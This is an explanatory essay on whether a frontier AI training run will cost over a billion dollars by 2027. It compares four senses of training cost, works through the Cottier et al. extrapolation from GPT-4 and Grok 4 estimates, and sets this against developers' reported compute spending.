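# Will training a frontier AI model cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, and can the cost trend be extrapolated?

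## What counts as the cost of training a frontier model?

Frontier models are the AI models that take the most computation to train at any given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one when it came out in March 2023, as was xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten with the most training computation when it was released. The researchers, from Stanford University and Epoch AI, an institute that collects data on AI development, estimated that the cost of training such a model had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. If the trend continued, they wrote, the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

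People who study training costs use the word "cost" in at least four senses, so checking the forecast takes some care. For GPT-4 alone, the figures range from about $40 million to about $800 million.

### Training runs, chips and compute

A language model consists largely of parameters, billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. These numbers start out close to random. During training, a program feeds text through the model in tokens (each a word or part of a word), measures how badly the model predicted each next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over a huge body of text until the developer stops it. The final training run is the computation that produces the released model. Before that run, engineers do smaller runs to test designs and settings, and some runs fail.

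Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding, and specialised chips can do many of these operations at once. Most frontier developers use graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Google also has its own design, the TPU. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) catalogues large AI systems, in which three generations of Nvidia chips dominated: the V100 until 2021, the A100 by 2023 and the H100 from 2024. One chip would take far too long to train a frontier model, so developers connect thousands with fast networking. The largest system in the catalogue, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips in March 2025 and needed about 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households use.

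Training compute is the amount of arithmetic in a training run, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Researchers estimate training compute in two ways. The first is to count operations from the design of the model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. A model with 100 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text would then need about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The second is to start from the hardware and how long it ran. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its model database, gives the example of ImageGPT, an image model that took 2,500 days of V100 time. A V100 can do at most 125 trillion operations a second, so if the run achieved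 30 per cent of that, it used 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Epoch AI lists GPT-4's training compute as 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Grok 4's as about 24 times that. The GPT-4 figure is based on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. Epoch AI grades it "speculative", which allows for the figure being up to 31 times too high or too low.

### Why developers buy larger runs

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, trained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured their loss, which is the average error in predicting the next token. When model size and data were well matched to the available compute, the loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

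These returns are poor by most standards, but they are predictable. A developer about to spend tens of millions of dollars can measure the curve on small models and estimate what a large one will achieve. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the trend in the range they tested, but noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, includes a minimum loss above zero in the formula and treats the law as a local empirical model, because slopes can differ between experimental regimes.

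A lower loss is also worth only what customers will pay for the better model. Sam Altman (2025), the chief executive of OpenAI, argued in *Three Observations* that each equal step in a model's intelligence takes a multiple of the resources used for the previous step, and that the economic value of these steps rises so fast that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. Measurements support the claim about resources, but the claim about economic value is a business judgement, and OpenAI depends on investors sharing it.

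### Four costs, with GPT-4 as the example

The amortised cost of a training run is the value the hardware loses during the run, plus the energy. The owner can still use the chips afterward to train the next model or serve customers, but they lose value as newer chips do the same work for less money. Cottier and colleagues assumed that hardware loses about 28 per cent of its value a year and charged each run for its share of that loss, counting servers and networking as well as chips. For GPT-4 this came to $40 million. The figure excludes buildings and training data.

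Cloud-price cost is a simpler measure, calculated by multiplying the number of chip-hours in the run by the hourly price of renting a chip from a cloud company. Across the models in the study, it was about twice the amortised cost on average, which would put GPT-4 at around $80 million. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) gives $78 million, as estimated by Epoch AI's researchers. The method tends to overstate what frontier developers pay, since most own their hardware or have private deals with a cloud provider.

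The acquisition cost is the up-front price of all the hardware used in a training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate it at $800 million for GPT-4, twenty times the amortised cost.

Development cost covers more than the other three senses of cost, though it is far from the largest in dollars. It includes the final training run, the experiments before it and the research staff. The amortised hardware cost for GPT-4's whole development was $90 million, excluding staff. Across the four models that the study examined in this way, staff pay, including company shares, made up 29 to 49 per cent of the total, and hardware 47 to 64 per cent. The hardware percentages imply a total for GPT-4 of roughly $140 million to $190 million. Altman's remark that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, which Stanford HAI quotes, fits this sense of cost best.

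All these figures are outside estimates with wide margins of error. Cottier and colleagues gave their amortised costs for GPU-trained models a 90 per cent range of 0.3 to 4 times the central value, so GPT-4's $40 million could be anywhere from $12 million to $160 million. Estimates of acquisition cost are more certain, to within about a factor of two. The upper end for GPT-4 is still $1.6 billion, so by that measure GPT-4, released in early 2023, may already have cost more than a billion dollars.

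Which cost to use depends on the question. A developer working out whether a model will earn back the resources it consumed needs the amortised cost. The cloud price is closer to what an outsider would pay to repeat a training run on rented machines. Acquisition cost shows how much capital a company must raise to compete, and how much it could lose if the model does poorly. Development cost shows how much it takes to create the model, starting from the first experiment.

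There is some disagreement about which costs to count by default. *Report on Frontier Model Training* counts the purchase of all the hardware plus up to a year of running costs, which comes to about $500 million for GPT-4, compared with about $60 million to rent the chips for the final run. It argues that the low rental rates used in such calculations are available only to customers who commit for years, often for most of the hardware's useful life, which makes the arrangement more like a mortgage than a rental. This seems right about barriers to entry, since a newcomer could not have rented GPT-4's cluster for a few months at the long-term rate. But it is an awkward way to price a single run, because the same cluster goes on to train other models, and if each is assigned the full purchase price, the total exceeds what the company spent.

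### Growth factors and logarithmic scales

A cost that is multiplied by 2.4 every year rises by more dollars each year. For example, a training cost of $10 million would rise by $14 million in the first year and by about $34 million in the second.

| Years later | Cost | Logarithm (base 10) of the cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | 7.00 |
| 1 | $24 million | 7.38 |
| 2 | $58 million | 7.76 |
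| 3 | $138 million | 8.14 |
| 4 | $332 million | 8.52 |

The cost rises by $14 million in the first year and by $194 million in the fourth, but its logarithm (the power of ten that equals the cost) rises by 0.38 every year. The five points therefore lie on a straight line on a chart whose vertical axis has equal spacing between $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion. Forecasters call this log-linear growth, which is the same as exponential growth.

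One unit on the logarithmic scale is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. Growth of 2.4 times a year is 0.38 orders of magnitude a year. A doubling is 0.30 orders of magnitude, so at this rate the cost doubles about every nine months.

The definition of cost affects when training costs reach a billion dollars. GPT-4's acquisition cost was twenty times its amortised cost. If both costs grow at the study's rate, the acquisition cost of the largest run will pass a billion dollars about three and a half years before the amortised cost does. Cloud prices and amortised cost differ by a factor of two, so choosing between them moves the date by only about nine months.

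### What would make the forecast true

The study's projection starts from GPT-4's amortised cost and concerns the most expensive "publicly announced" model by the start of 2027. This suggests that the forecast comes true only if, before 1 January 2027, a developer has announced a model whose final training run had an amortised cost of about a billion dollars or more, in 2023 dollars. Shorter versions of the claim leave out most of these conditions. The summary in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives only "over a billion dollars by 2027", which could be read in several ways.

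The answer depends most on which costs are counted. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours on Colossus. That would cost $490 million at rental prices of around $2 an hour, and Epoch gets the same figure from depreciation and power. (Cloud prices were on average twice the amortised cost for older models, but the two are equal here.) Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware of Colossus cost about $7 billion. There is no direct estimate of Grok 4's development cost. Cottier and colleagues put the total computing for a model at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. Applying that median to Grok 4 gives about $1.1 billion before salaries.

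| Sense of "cost" | Estimate for Grok 4 | Over a billion dollars? |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised | $490 million | No |
| Cloud-price | $490 million | No |
| Acquisition | about $7 billion | Yes |
| Development | about $1.1 billion, plus staff | Probably |

The acquisition result holds even if xAI used only part of Colossus. A seventh of it would still have cost a billion dollars, and a run of 246 million chip-hours would have taken about a year on that seventh.

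The deadline matters a good deal, though less than the kind of cost. "By 2027" most naturally means before the year begins, which in early December 2026 leaves less than a month, but some readers will take it to mean at any time during 2027. Costs grow by a factor of 2.4 a year on the study's trend, so allowing the extra year has the same effect as lowering the threshold at the start of 2027 from $1 billion to about $420 million. The answer also depends on whether the model has to be trained or published by the deadline. Cottier and colleagues date models by publication, and GPT-4 came out seven months after its training ended, so a run that finished in autumn 2026 could count as a 2027 model.

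The study's test requires the developer to announce the model publicly, but not its cost, which companies seldom disclose. A billion-dollar training run would not count if the developer never announced the model, even if the spending were well documented. If the developer announces the model but not the cost, outsiders have to estimate it. Given the study's error range, an estimate of exactly $1 billion means the true cost could be anywhere from $300 million to $4 billion.

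Inflation makes little difference. Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2024) republishes Epoch AI's figures in constant 2023 dollars, adjusted using the US consumer price index. If prices rose by 3 per cent a year, $1 billion in 2023 dollars would be about $1.13 billion in 2027 dollars. Training costs, growing 2.4-fold a year, rise by the same proportion in less than two months.

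## How was the billion-dollar projection made?

Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of each frontier model's final training run and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of those costs. They then increased GPT-4's cost at the line's growth rate until it passed a billion dollars. A reader can redo this last step by hand. Estimating the costs is harder because developers rarely disclose what they paid. The choice of GPT-4 as the starting point strongly affects the result.

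Figures from two versions of the study are in circulation. The first version, from May 2024, covers 45 models and gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1 around the growth rate of 2.4 times a year. The web summary that Cottier and colleagues published in June has the same numbers. The latest version covers 41 models and gives a 90 per cent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. This interval is narrower almost entirely because the confidence level is lower, so the estimate did not become noticeably more precise between versions.

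### Which models are in the sample

Cottier and colleagues took the models from Epoch AI's database of notable AI models, which had 796 entries when they first used it. They kept the 276 models that had an estimate of training compute and came out between 1 October 2015, roughly when very large training runs began, and 31 December 2023. From these, they selected the frontier models by each model's rank on the day it came out, so a model that qualified in 2017 stays in the sample even if it is small by today's standards.

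The number ten is a judgement call, but it makes little difference, since the top three, five or twenty models give similar growth rates. But selecting models by how far they stood above the long-run trend in compute gave slower cost growth, because that rule left out many of the early models. The researchers preferred the top ten because that selection depends less on which models outside the frontier the database contains.

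Ranking by compute selects models with very different costs. In Epoch AI's cost table, AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program from October 2017, cost about $600,000. JFT, a Google image model from three months earlier, used slightly more compute but cost about $20,000. This thirtyfold gap is extreme, but it gives an idea of how widely the points scatter around the trend line.

### From hardware prices to the cost of a run

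Cottier and colleagues collected 142 prices for 24 kinds of chip between 2015 and 2023, 52 for purchase and 90 for cloud rental. If they had only the price of a single chip, they multiplied it by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, and then by 1.23 to cover the network between servers. Nvidia's A100 sold for $15,000 in 2020, and with the server factor of 1.66 specific to that chip, it comes to about $31,000 installed. They multiplied the cost per installed chip by the number of chips to get the acquisition cost.

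The next step is to work out what the hardware was worth when training began. The study assumes that it loses 0.14 orders of magnitude of value a year, the rate at which a chip's performance per dollar had been improving:

value at the start = acquisition cost × 10^(−0.14 × years since the hardware became available)

The run is then charged for the value that the hardware loses while training goes on:

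amortised hardware cost ≈ value at the start × 0.32 × length of the run in years

The 0.32 is 0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of ten, which converts the yearly loss into the rate of loss when training starts. The formula is approximate because it assumes the value falls in a straight line over the run. For a full year, it gives a loss of 32 per cent of the starting value instead of the exact 28 per cent, but for runs of a few months the error is tiny. The researchers used the approximation because they often knew the total chip-hours of a run without knowing how many chips it used or for how long.

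Energy has its own formula:

energy cost = chip-hours × rated power per chip in kilowatts × share of that power actually drawn × data-centre overhead × electricity price per kilowatt-hour

The researchers assumed that GPU servers draw 75 per cent of their rated power on average and TPU servers 43 per cent. The rated power includes each chip's share of the server. Cooling and power distribution add 10 per cent in data centres owned by the largest cloud companies and 25 per cent elsewhere. The electricity price is the industrial average for the year the model came out.

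### The calculation for GPT-4

A rough calculation for GPT-4, using rounded inputs, comes close to the published figure. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) puts GPT-4's training run at 90 to 100 days, or about 0.26 years.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition cost | the study's estimate | $800 million |
| Value after about two years | $800 million × 10^(−0.28) | $420 million |
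| Value lost during the run | $420 million × 0.32 × 0.26 | $35 million |
| With energy at 9 per cent of the total | $35 million ÷ 0.91 | about $39 million |

The published estimate is $40 million. By the study's rules, which allow 90 days between a GPU's release and its delivery, two years slightly overstates the hardware's age at the start of training. The A100, which GPT-4 reportedly used, came out in May 2020, and GPT-4's training ended in August 2022, so the hardware was about 21 months old when training began. Using 21 months gives $38 million without energy and $42 million with it, which also rounds to $40 million.

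The 9 per cent for energy is the average across the models in the study. Chips average 44 per cent of the cost, the rest of the server 29 per cent and the network 17 per cent. For a $40 million run, that would be around $18 million for chips, $12 million for servers, $7 million for networking and $4 million for energy. The split is only partly measured, because the researchers assumed the same network share for every cluster and based the server share on just three comparisons between the price of an Nvidia chip and the price of a full server.

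Depreciation is the assumption most open to argument. Cottier and colleagues took their rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year from a study of GPU performance at 32-bit precision, and they note that the rate would be higher if it included gains from the less precise number formats that AI training now uses. When they reran the analysis with a rate of 0.10, costs fell by 15 per cent on average. Costs rose by 10 per cent at 0.18 and by 30 per cent at an extreme 0.3. The effect is small because faster depreciation makes the hardware cheaper when training starts but also uses up more of its value during the run. The growth rate of costs did not change significantly in any of these cases.

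Actual prices may have fallen more slowly than any of those rates. The study's price list puts the A100 at $15,000 in 2020 and $12,500 in 2022, a drop of 17 per cent in about two years, while the formula assumes a drop of 48 per cent over the same period. If GPT-4's hardware had lost value at the slower rate, the run would have used up only about $16 million of that value. Two prices for one chip are weak evidence, and a chip's value can drop quickly once its successor is widely available. But unlike the purchase price, the amortised cost of a run depends on an assumption about the hardware's future value.

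### The problem of Google's chips

Google trained many of the models in the sample on its own TPUs, which it does not sell, so they have no purchase price. Cottier and colleagues estimated what a TPU costs Google in two ways. The lower estimate scales the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia H100 by the TPU's relative performance and age, and leaves out Google's design costs. The higher estimate is the price of a GPU with similar performance, which includes the chip seller's profit. For the TPU v4, released in 2021, the estimates were about $2,200 and $12,100. The researchers used their geometric mean (the midpoint on a logarithmic scale), about $5,200.

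Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $30 million to train and GPT-4 cost $40 million, although Gemini Ultra used more than twice the compute. This is partly because Google avoids the markup that other developers pay on GPUs. The TPU v4 was also about two years old when Gemini Ultra's training began, so by the study's formula it had lost about half its value. The cost of a TPU-trained model could be a fifth of the estimate or five times as much, so it is far from certain that Gemini Ultra cost less than GPT-4.

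### Checking the estimates

The cloud-price method provides a check on these estimates because it requires no assumption about depreciation. Cottier and colleagues matched each model with the rental price of its chips at the developer's most likely cloud provider, such as Microsoft for OpenAI, around the time the developer would have obtained the hardware. They used the rate for three-year commitments because quotes they requested from cloud companies suggested that large customers pay well below the list price. The resulting costs were about twice as high on average as the estimates that depend on depreciation, so the check supports the growth rate much better than the dollar figures.

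The researchers could compare their estimates with what the developers had reported for two models. Meta's training log for OPT-175B, its replication of GPT-3, records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or about $2 million. The study's estimate was $1.5 million at cloud prices and $700,000 by amortisation. An international group of researchers trained the other model, BLOOM, with a grant of €3 million. The final run used 37 per cent of the project's energy, and applying that share to the grant suggests a cost of about $1.2 million. The study's estimate was $2 million at cloud prices and $800,000 to $900,000 by amortisation.

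The amortised cost estimates were too low for both models, by about two thirds for OPT-175B and about a third for BLOOM. The comparison is not entirely fair, because both runs were small and a developer that rents its hardware pays more than the hardware loses in value. But if estimates for the largest models are also too low, GPT-4 cost more than $40 million and a billion-dollar run should happen earlier than projected. Cottier and colleagues make this point in the latest version of their paper. They cite press reports on training costs, including an interview in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave earlier dates, and the higher costs calculated from cloud prices.

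### Fitting the line

With a cost and a publication date for each model, the researchers fitted a straight line by linear regression:

logarithm of cost = starting level + 0.38 × years

The slope of 0.38 corresponds to cost growing 2.4 times a year, and the 90 per cent interval of 2.0 to 2.9 corresponds to slopes from 0.30 to 0.46. The fit has an R-squared of 0.58, so a model's date accounts for 58 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of cost. The rest is scatter among models of similar age, which raises doubts about how far the line can be trusted.

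At cloud prices, training costs grow by a factor of 2.5 a year. Excluding models trained on TPUs raises that to about 3.0. In the first version of the study, the figure without TPUs was 2.9, and its difference from the main result was statistically significant. Excluding TPUs probably raises the rate because the study prices every generation of TPU at roughly $5,000, while the price of Nvidia's leading chip rose from about $5,700 in 2016 to $15,000 in 2020. Google's later models therefore look cheap next to models trained on Nvidia chips, which lowers the estimated growth rate when they are included.

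One argument for using the higher rate is that the forecast is about the most expensive run in the world, and a developer that has to buy its chips from Nvidia is more likely than Google to pay for that run. But leaving out the TPU models removes about half the sample (the first version had 23 models without them), and Google is too large a developer to ignore. Cottier and colleagues kept 2.4 as their main estimate.

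They were more confident in the growth rate than in any single cost. If all the estimates are too low by the same factor, the trend line is too low but its slope is still correct. The slope would be wrong only if the error changed over time, for instance if developers had become more secretive about their hardware and recent estimates erred more in one direction.

### Extending the line to a billion dollars

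The extrapolation starts at $40 million in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. A billion dollars is 25 times as much, and the logarithm of 25 is 1.398. The time needed to get there is this number divided by the logarithm of the growth rate:

1.398 ÷ 0.380 = 3.68 years

This leads to November 2026. The same calculation with other growth rates and starting costs gives quite different dates.

| Starting cost in March 2023 | Growth per year | Logarithm of growth | Years to $1 billion | Date |
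|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 2.0 | 0.301 | 4.64 | November 2027 |
| $40 million | 2.4 | 0.380 | 3.68 | November 2026 |
| $40 million | 2.9 | 0.462 | 3.02 | March 2026 |
| $40 million | 3.0 (no TPU models) | 0.477 | 2.93 | February 2026 |
| $12 million | 2.4 | 0.380 | 5.05 | April 2028 |
| $160 million | 2.4 | 0.380 | 2.09 | April 2025 |

If costs grew 2.4 times a year, the largest training run would pass a billion dollars about six weeks before the start of 2027 and cost about $1.1 billion by then. The forecast would be wrong if the growth rate were 2.3 times a year, because the cost wouldn't reach a billion dollars until late January 2027. Across the 90 per cent interval for the growth rate, the possible dates for reaching a billion dollars span 20 months, and the cost on 1 January 2027 ranges from about $560 million to $2.3 billion.

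The last two rows of the table use the two ends of the study's error range for the cost of GPT-4, and their dates are three years apart. Uncertainty about GPT-4's cost in 2022 therefore affects the projected date more than uncertainty about the growth rate does. Over longer projections, the growth rate matters more because an error in it compounds every year, unlike an error in the starting cost.

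The projection also starts from GPT-4, which cost far more than the typical frontier model of early 2023. A forecast made from the fitted regression line would start at that typical cost. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-3.5, released four months before GPT-4, cost $5 million, as did Google's PaLM 2, released two months after GPT-4. Falcon-180B, released that September by the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, cost $10 million. Starting from $5 million and growing 2.4 times a year, the cost would not reach a billion dollars until April 2029.

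Starting from GPT-4 is reasonable because the question here is about the largest run. But the calculation then assumes that the most expensive model will be as far above the average in 2027 as GPT-4 was in 2023, and the regression provides no evidence for that. The record cost has risen unevenly. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, cost about $4 million in December 2019, and nothing in the table cost appreciably more until GPT-3.5 reached $5 million almost three years later. GPT-4 then cost eight times as much as GPT-3.5. Between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-4, the record grew by a factor of about 2.2 a year, which would put the first billion-dollar run in May 2027. This rate depends on only two models, but it measures growth in the highest training cost more directly than the regression does.

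The paper's abstract also uses the term "development costs" loosely. It says that runs will pass a billion dollars if the trend of growing development costs continues, but the calculation uses the amortised cost of the final run, without experiments or staff. Cottier and colleagues estimated full development costs for only four models, too few for a trend. They calculated staff costs by counting the contributors to each model, 25 for GPT-3 and 284 for GPT-4, and assuming that a typical contributor spent a fifth of their working time on it, with median pay of $330,000 a year including shares. They warn against extrapolating staff's share of the cost from so little data.

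### What the researchers said about its limits

The projection holds only if the trend continues. Cottier and colleagues argued only briefly that it would, reasoning that costs had grown exponentially for eight years and growth was therefore unlikely to stall in the next few. They expected electric power to become an obstacle, and in the web summary they added investment, since developers will struggle to raise the money unless investors believe the returns justify it. The study does not model either obstacle, and its regression includes nothing that would slow growth as costs rise.

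The researchers also noted that they had to rely on public information, which may be biased, and that they could not predict hardware or software improvements that might let developers reach the same result for less money.

Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, was similarly careful about a separate projection of hardware costs to 2030. He told the journalist David Meyer that the central forecast was "a naive extrapolation" from historical data, and that one taking everything into account might look different. Meyer (2024), in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, also reports Sevilla's estimate that training costs were roughly tripling each year. Sevilla used a simpler method than the cost study, dividing the fourfold yearly growth in compute by the 1.3-fold yearly gain in hardware efficiency to get about 3.1.

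### Epoch AI's newer growth rate

Epoch AI has since published a higher figure for the growth in training costs, 3.5 times a year, on its *Trends in AI* page, updated on 5 November 2026. The page gives no starting year or margin of error for this figure. People sometimes quote it as growth "since 2020", but the page uses those words for the compute used to train frontier language models, which has grown fivefold a year.

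Sevilla's shortcut would now give a similar rate of cost growth. Epoch AI estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar has improved by 1.49 times a year since 2023. Dividing growth in compute of 5 times a year by 1.49 gives cost growth of about 3.4 times a year. Epoch AI's summary of key findings gives a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6 times a year for the growth in compute, which implies cost growth of 2.7 to 4.0 times a year. This range is only approximate because it applies the recent improvement in chips to the whole period since 2020.

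The two growth rates therefore measure somewhat different things. The 2.4 comes from costs calculated for individual frontier models of every kind since late 2015, including image models and game-playing systems. The 3.5 appears alongside a compute trend for language models alone, over a period in which developers were spending heavily on them. Epoch AI's own pages don't consistently use one rate. *Data on AI Models*, last updated in September 2025, still gives 2.4 times a year, but under a heading that gives a doubling time of eight months, which is equivalent to 2.8 times a year. Outside Epoch AI, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, cite the 2024 study but describe the cost of the leading edge as growing by two to three and a half times a year, a range that includes both estimates.

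With growth of 3.5 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million, the largest training run would have reached a billion dollars in October 2025 and would cost about $4.7 billion at the start of 2027. Grok 4, released in July 2025, is a partial test. Growth of 2.4 times a year would put the largest run at that date at about $300 million, and growth of 3.5 times a year would put it at about $730 million. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million, which implies growth of about 2.9 times a year since GPT-4. That is closest to the study's result without TPU models, as one might expect for a model trained on Nvidia chips. But if the estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are each uncertain by a factor of three or four, this comparison can't rule out either 2.4 or 3.5.

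## Has any training run cost a billion dollars yet?

As of July 2026, the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database had cost several hundred million dollars, well short of a billion. But the database has costs for only some models, and OpenAI and Anthropic now spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing. One of their recent runs may have cost more than a billion dollars, though no one outside the company could show it.

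### Estimates for single models

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the highest amortised cost in the database over time, in 2023 dollars. The latest point, for July 2026, is roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, or about $400 million. Grok 4's $490 million is about $460 million in 2023 dollars, so that model, which xAI released in July 2025, probably still holds the record.

A year without a new record would break the trend. If costs had grown 2.4 times a year from Grok 4, the largest run would have passed a billion dollars in about May 2026. Developers may have stopped raising the cost of their largest runs, but given how fast their total spending on computing has grown, it seems more likely that they kept raising it and published too little for Epoch AI to estimate it.

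Even the Grok 4 figure is partly guesswork. Epoch AI started from what was known about the training of Grok 3, xAI's previous model, and made assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up since. It estimates that the run took 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At an industrial price of around 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $25 million, so about 95 per cent of the $490 million is for hardware.

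Most other figures published since GPT-4 are cloud-price costs. Visual Capitalist's *Charted* reproduces several from Stanford's 2025 AI Index, adjusted for inflation: $79 million for GPT-4, $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and $107 million for xAI's Grok-2. The figure for Gemini 1.0 Ultra is more than six times its amortised cost of $30 million, so comparing it with another model's amortised cost would be misleading. At cloud prices, the record cost rose from $79 million for GPT-4 to $490 million for Grok 4, growing 2.2 times a year, compared with 2.9 times a year for amortised costs.

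For OpenAI's models after GPT-4, even the amount of computation is uncertain. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5, from February 2025, at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times GPT-4's training compute, and marks the estimate as low-precision. It gives no specific estimate for GPT-4.1, but judges that it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP because it performed better than GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by then. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from its benchmark scores, a method that can be badly wrong if a developer has found a more efficient way to train.

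### How much research compute goes to final runs

Researchers can also estimate these costs from a company's accounts if they know what share of its computing goes to final training runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that share for OpenAI and for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

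Their denominator is each company's spending on research compute, meaning all the computing it pays for in research and development. Besides the final runs, this covers experiments at various scales, the generation of artificial training data, and models that the company never releases. Epoch AI estimated in earlier work that OpenAI's total was about $5 billion in 2024, counting payments to cloud companies and not the capital cost of data centres. It combined training and research because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them.

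The numerator is the cost of the final runs for the models that came out of that spending. A company pays for training some months before it releases a model, so Denain and Wu matched each period of spending with the models released one quarter later. MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025, for example, goes with its models released in calendar 2025. For the two Chinese companies, they converted each model's training compute into dollars:

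cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for most training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour for an Nvidia H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections.

The formula can be applied to GPT-4.5, though Denain and Wu did not do so. At 25 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes 72 million chip-hours and costs $144 million. The cost falls to $77 million with 35 per cent utilisation and a price of $1.50, and rises to $360 million with 15 per cent and $3.

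| Company | Research compute | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax, Oct 2024 – Sept 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The $480 million estimate for OpenAI covers several models, mainly GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, the reasoning model o3 and the video generator Sora Turbo. If it is roughly right, none of their training runs cost close to a billion dollars.

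The margins of error are wide. Denain and Wu ran 50,000 simulations with different values for utilisation, price and, where a developer had disclosed too little, training compute. In each simulation they applied one utilisation rate and one price to all of a company's models, reasoning that these depend more on the market and the period than on the model, so errors in them do not average out across models. The assumed spreads in utilisation and price alone give a 90 per cent range whose top is about four times its bottom.

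MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 per cent, with a range of 6.4 to 23.5 per cent. Denain and Wu treat this as a lower bound because they could remove Hailuo's training from the numerator but not its research from the denominator. A proportionally similar range around OpenAI's 9.6 per cent would be about 5 to 18 per cent.

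The shares measure spending, not computation. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending. Z.ai's total also excludes hardware the company owns, which makes its share look slightly too high.

OpenAI's share is the most relevant of the three for a billion-dollar run. A company at the frontier has to find out for itself which ideas work at scale, while a company further back can learn from publications, rumours and the outputs of stronger models, and so spend more of its budget on actual training runs. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu say three companies are too few to settle the question. OpenAI's share also covers only a single year, which was two years ago.

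Cottier and colleagues found that the median ratio of a model's total computing to that of its final run was 2.2, which implies a much larger share for the final run, 45 per cent. The two results are compatible because their 2024 study counted only the computing for one model, while Denain and Wu counted everything a company spends on research, including work on models that will be released later or never. Applying the 45 per cent to a company's whole research budget would overstate the final run's cost several times over.

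### What OpenAI and Anthropic spend

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company needs to sell shares to the American public, on 26 October and amended it a week later. The filing gives outsiders audited or company-reported figures, where before they had mostly leaks. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion in the same period of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The research firm Sacra reports that the amended filing added $9.9 billion for the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to $18.8 billion. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) puts the annual rate at close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023.

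These totals cover the whole company, including the cost of running Claude for customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the $8.9 billion for the first half of the year went to research and development, and estimates that less than a third went to serving customers. The split for 2025 was similar. Epoch AI, using figures obtained by the news site The Information, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research that year, or 60 per cent of the total, and $2.7 billion on compute for customers. The leaked figures are consistent with the filing, in which Anthropic reported $4.4 billion of compute and infrastructure expense for the first nine months of 2025. A full-year total of $6.8 billion leaves $2.4 billion for the last quarter, up from $2.0 billion in the third.

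OpenAI spends more, but less detail is available. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. It also estimates that the company divided its 2025 computing about evenly between research and serving users. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by the newsletter writer capefearadvisors, cites a leaked audited statement that puts OpenAI's total 2025 costs at $34 billion, with close to half going to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. That is also about $17 billion, although some of the payments to Microsoft may have been for things other than computing.

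### From company totals to a single run

A quick calculation suggests that a billion-dollar run is well within reach. If Anthropic spends $40 billion a year on computing, puts half of that toward research, and uses a tenth of the research compute for final runs, those runs cost $2 billion a year in total.

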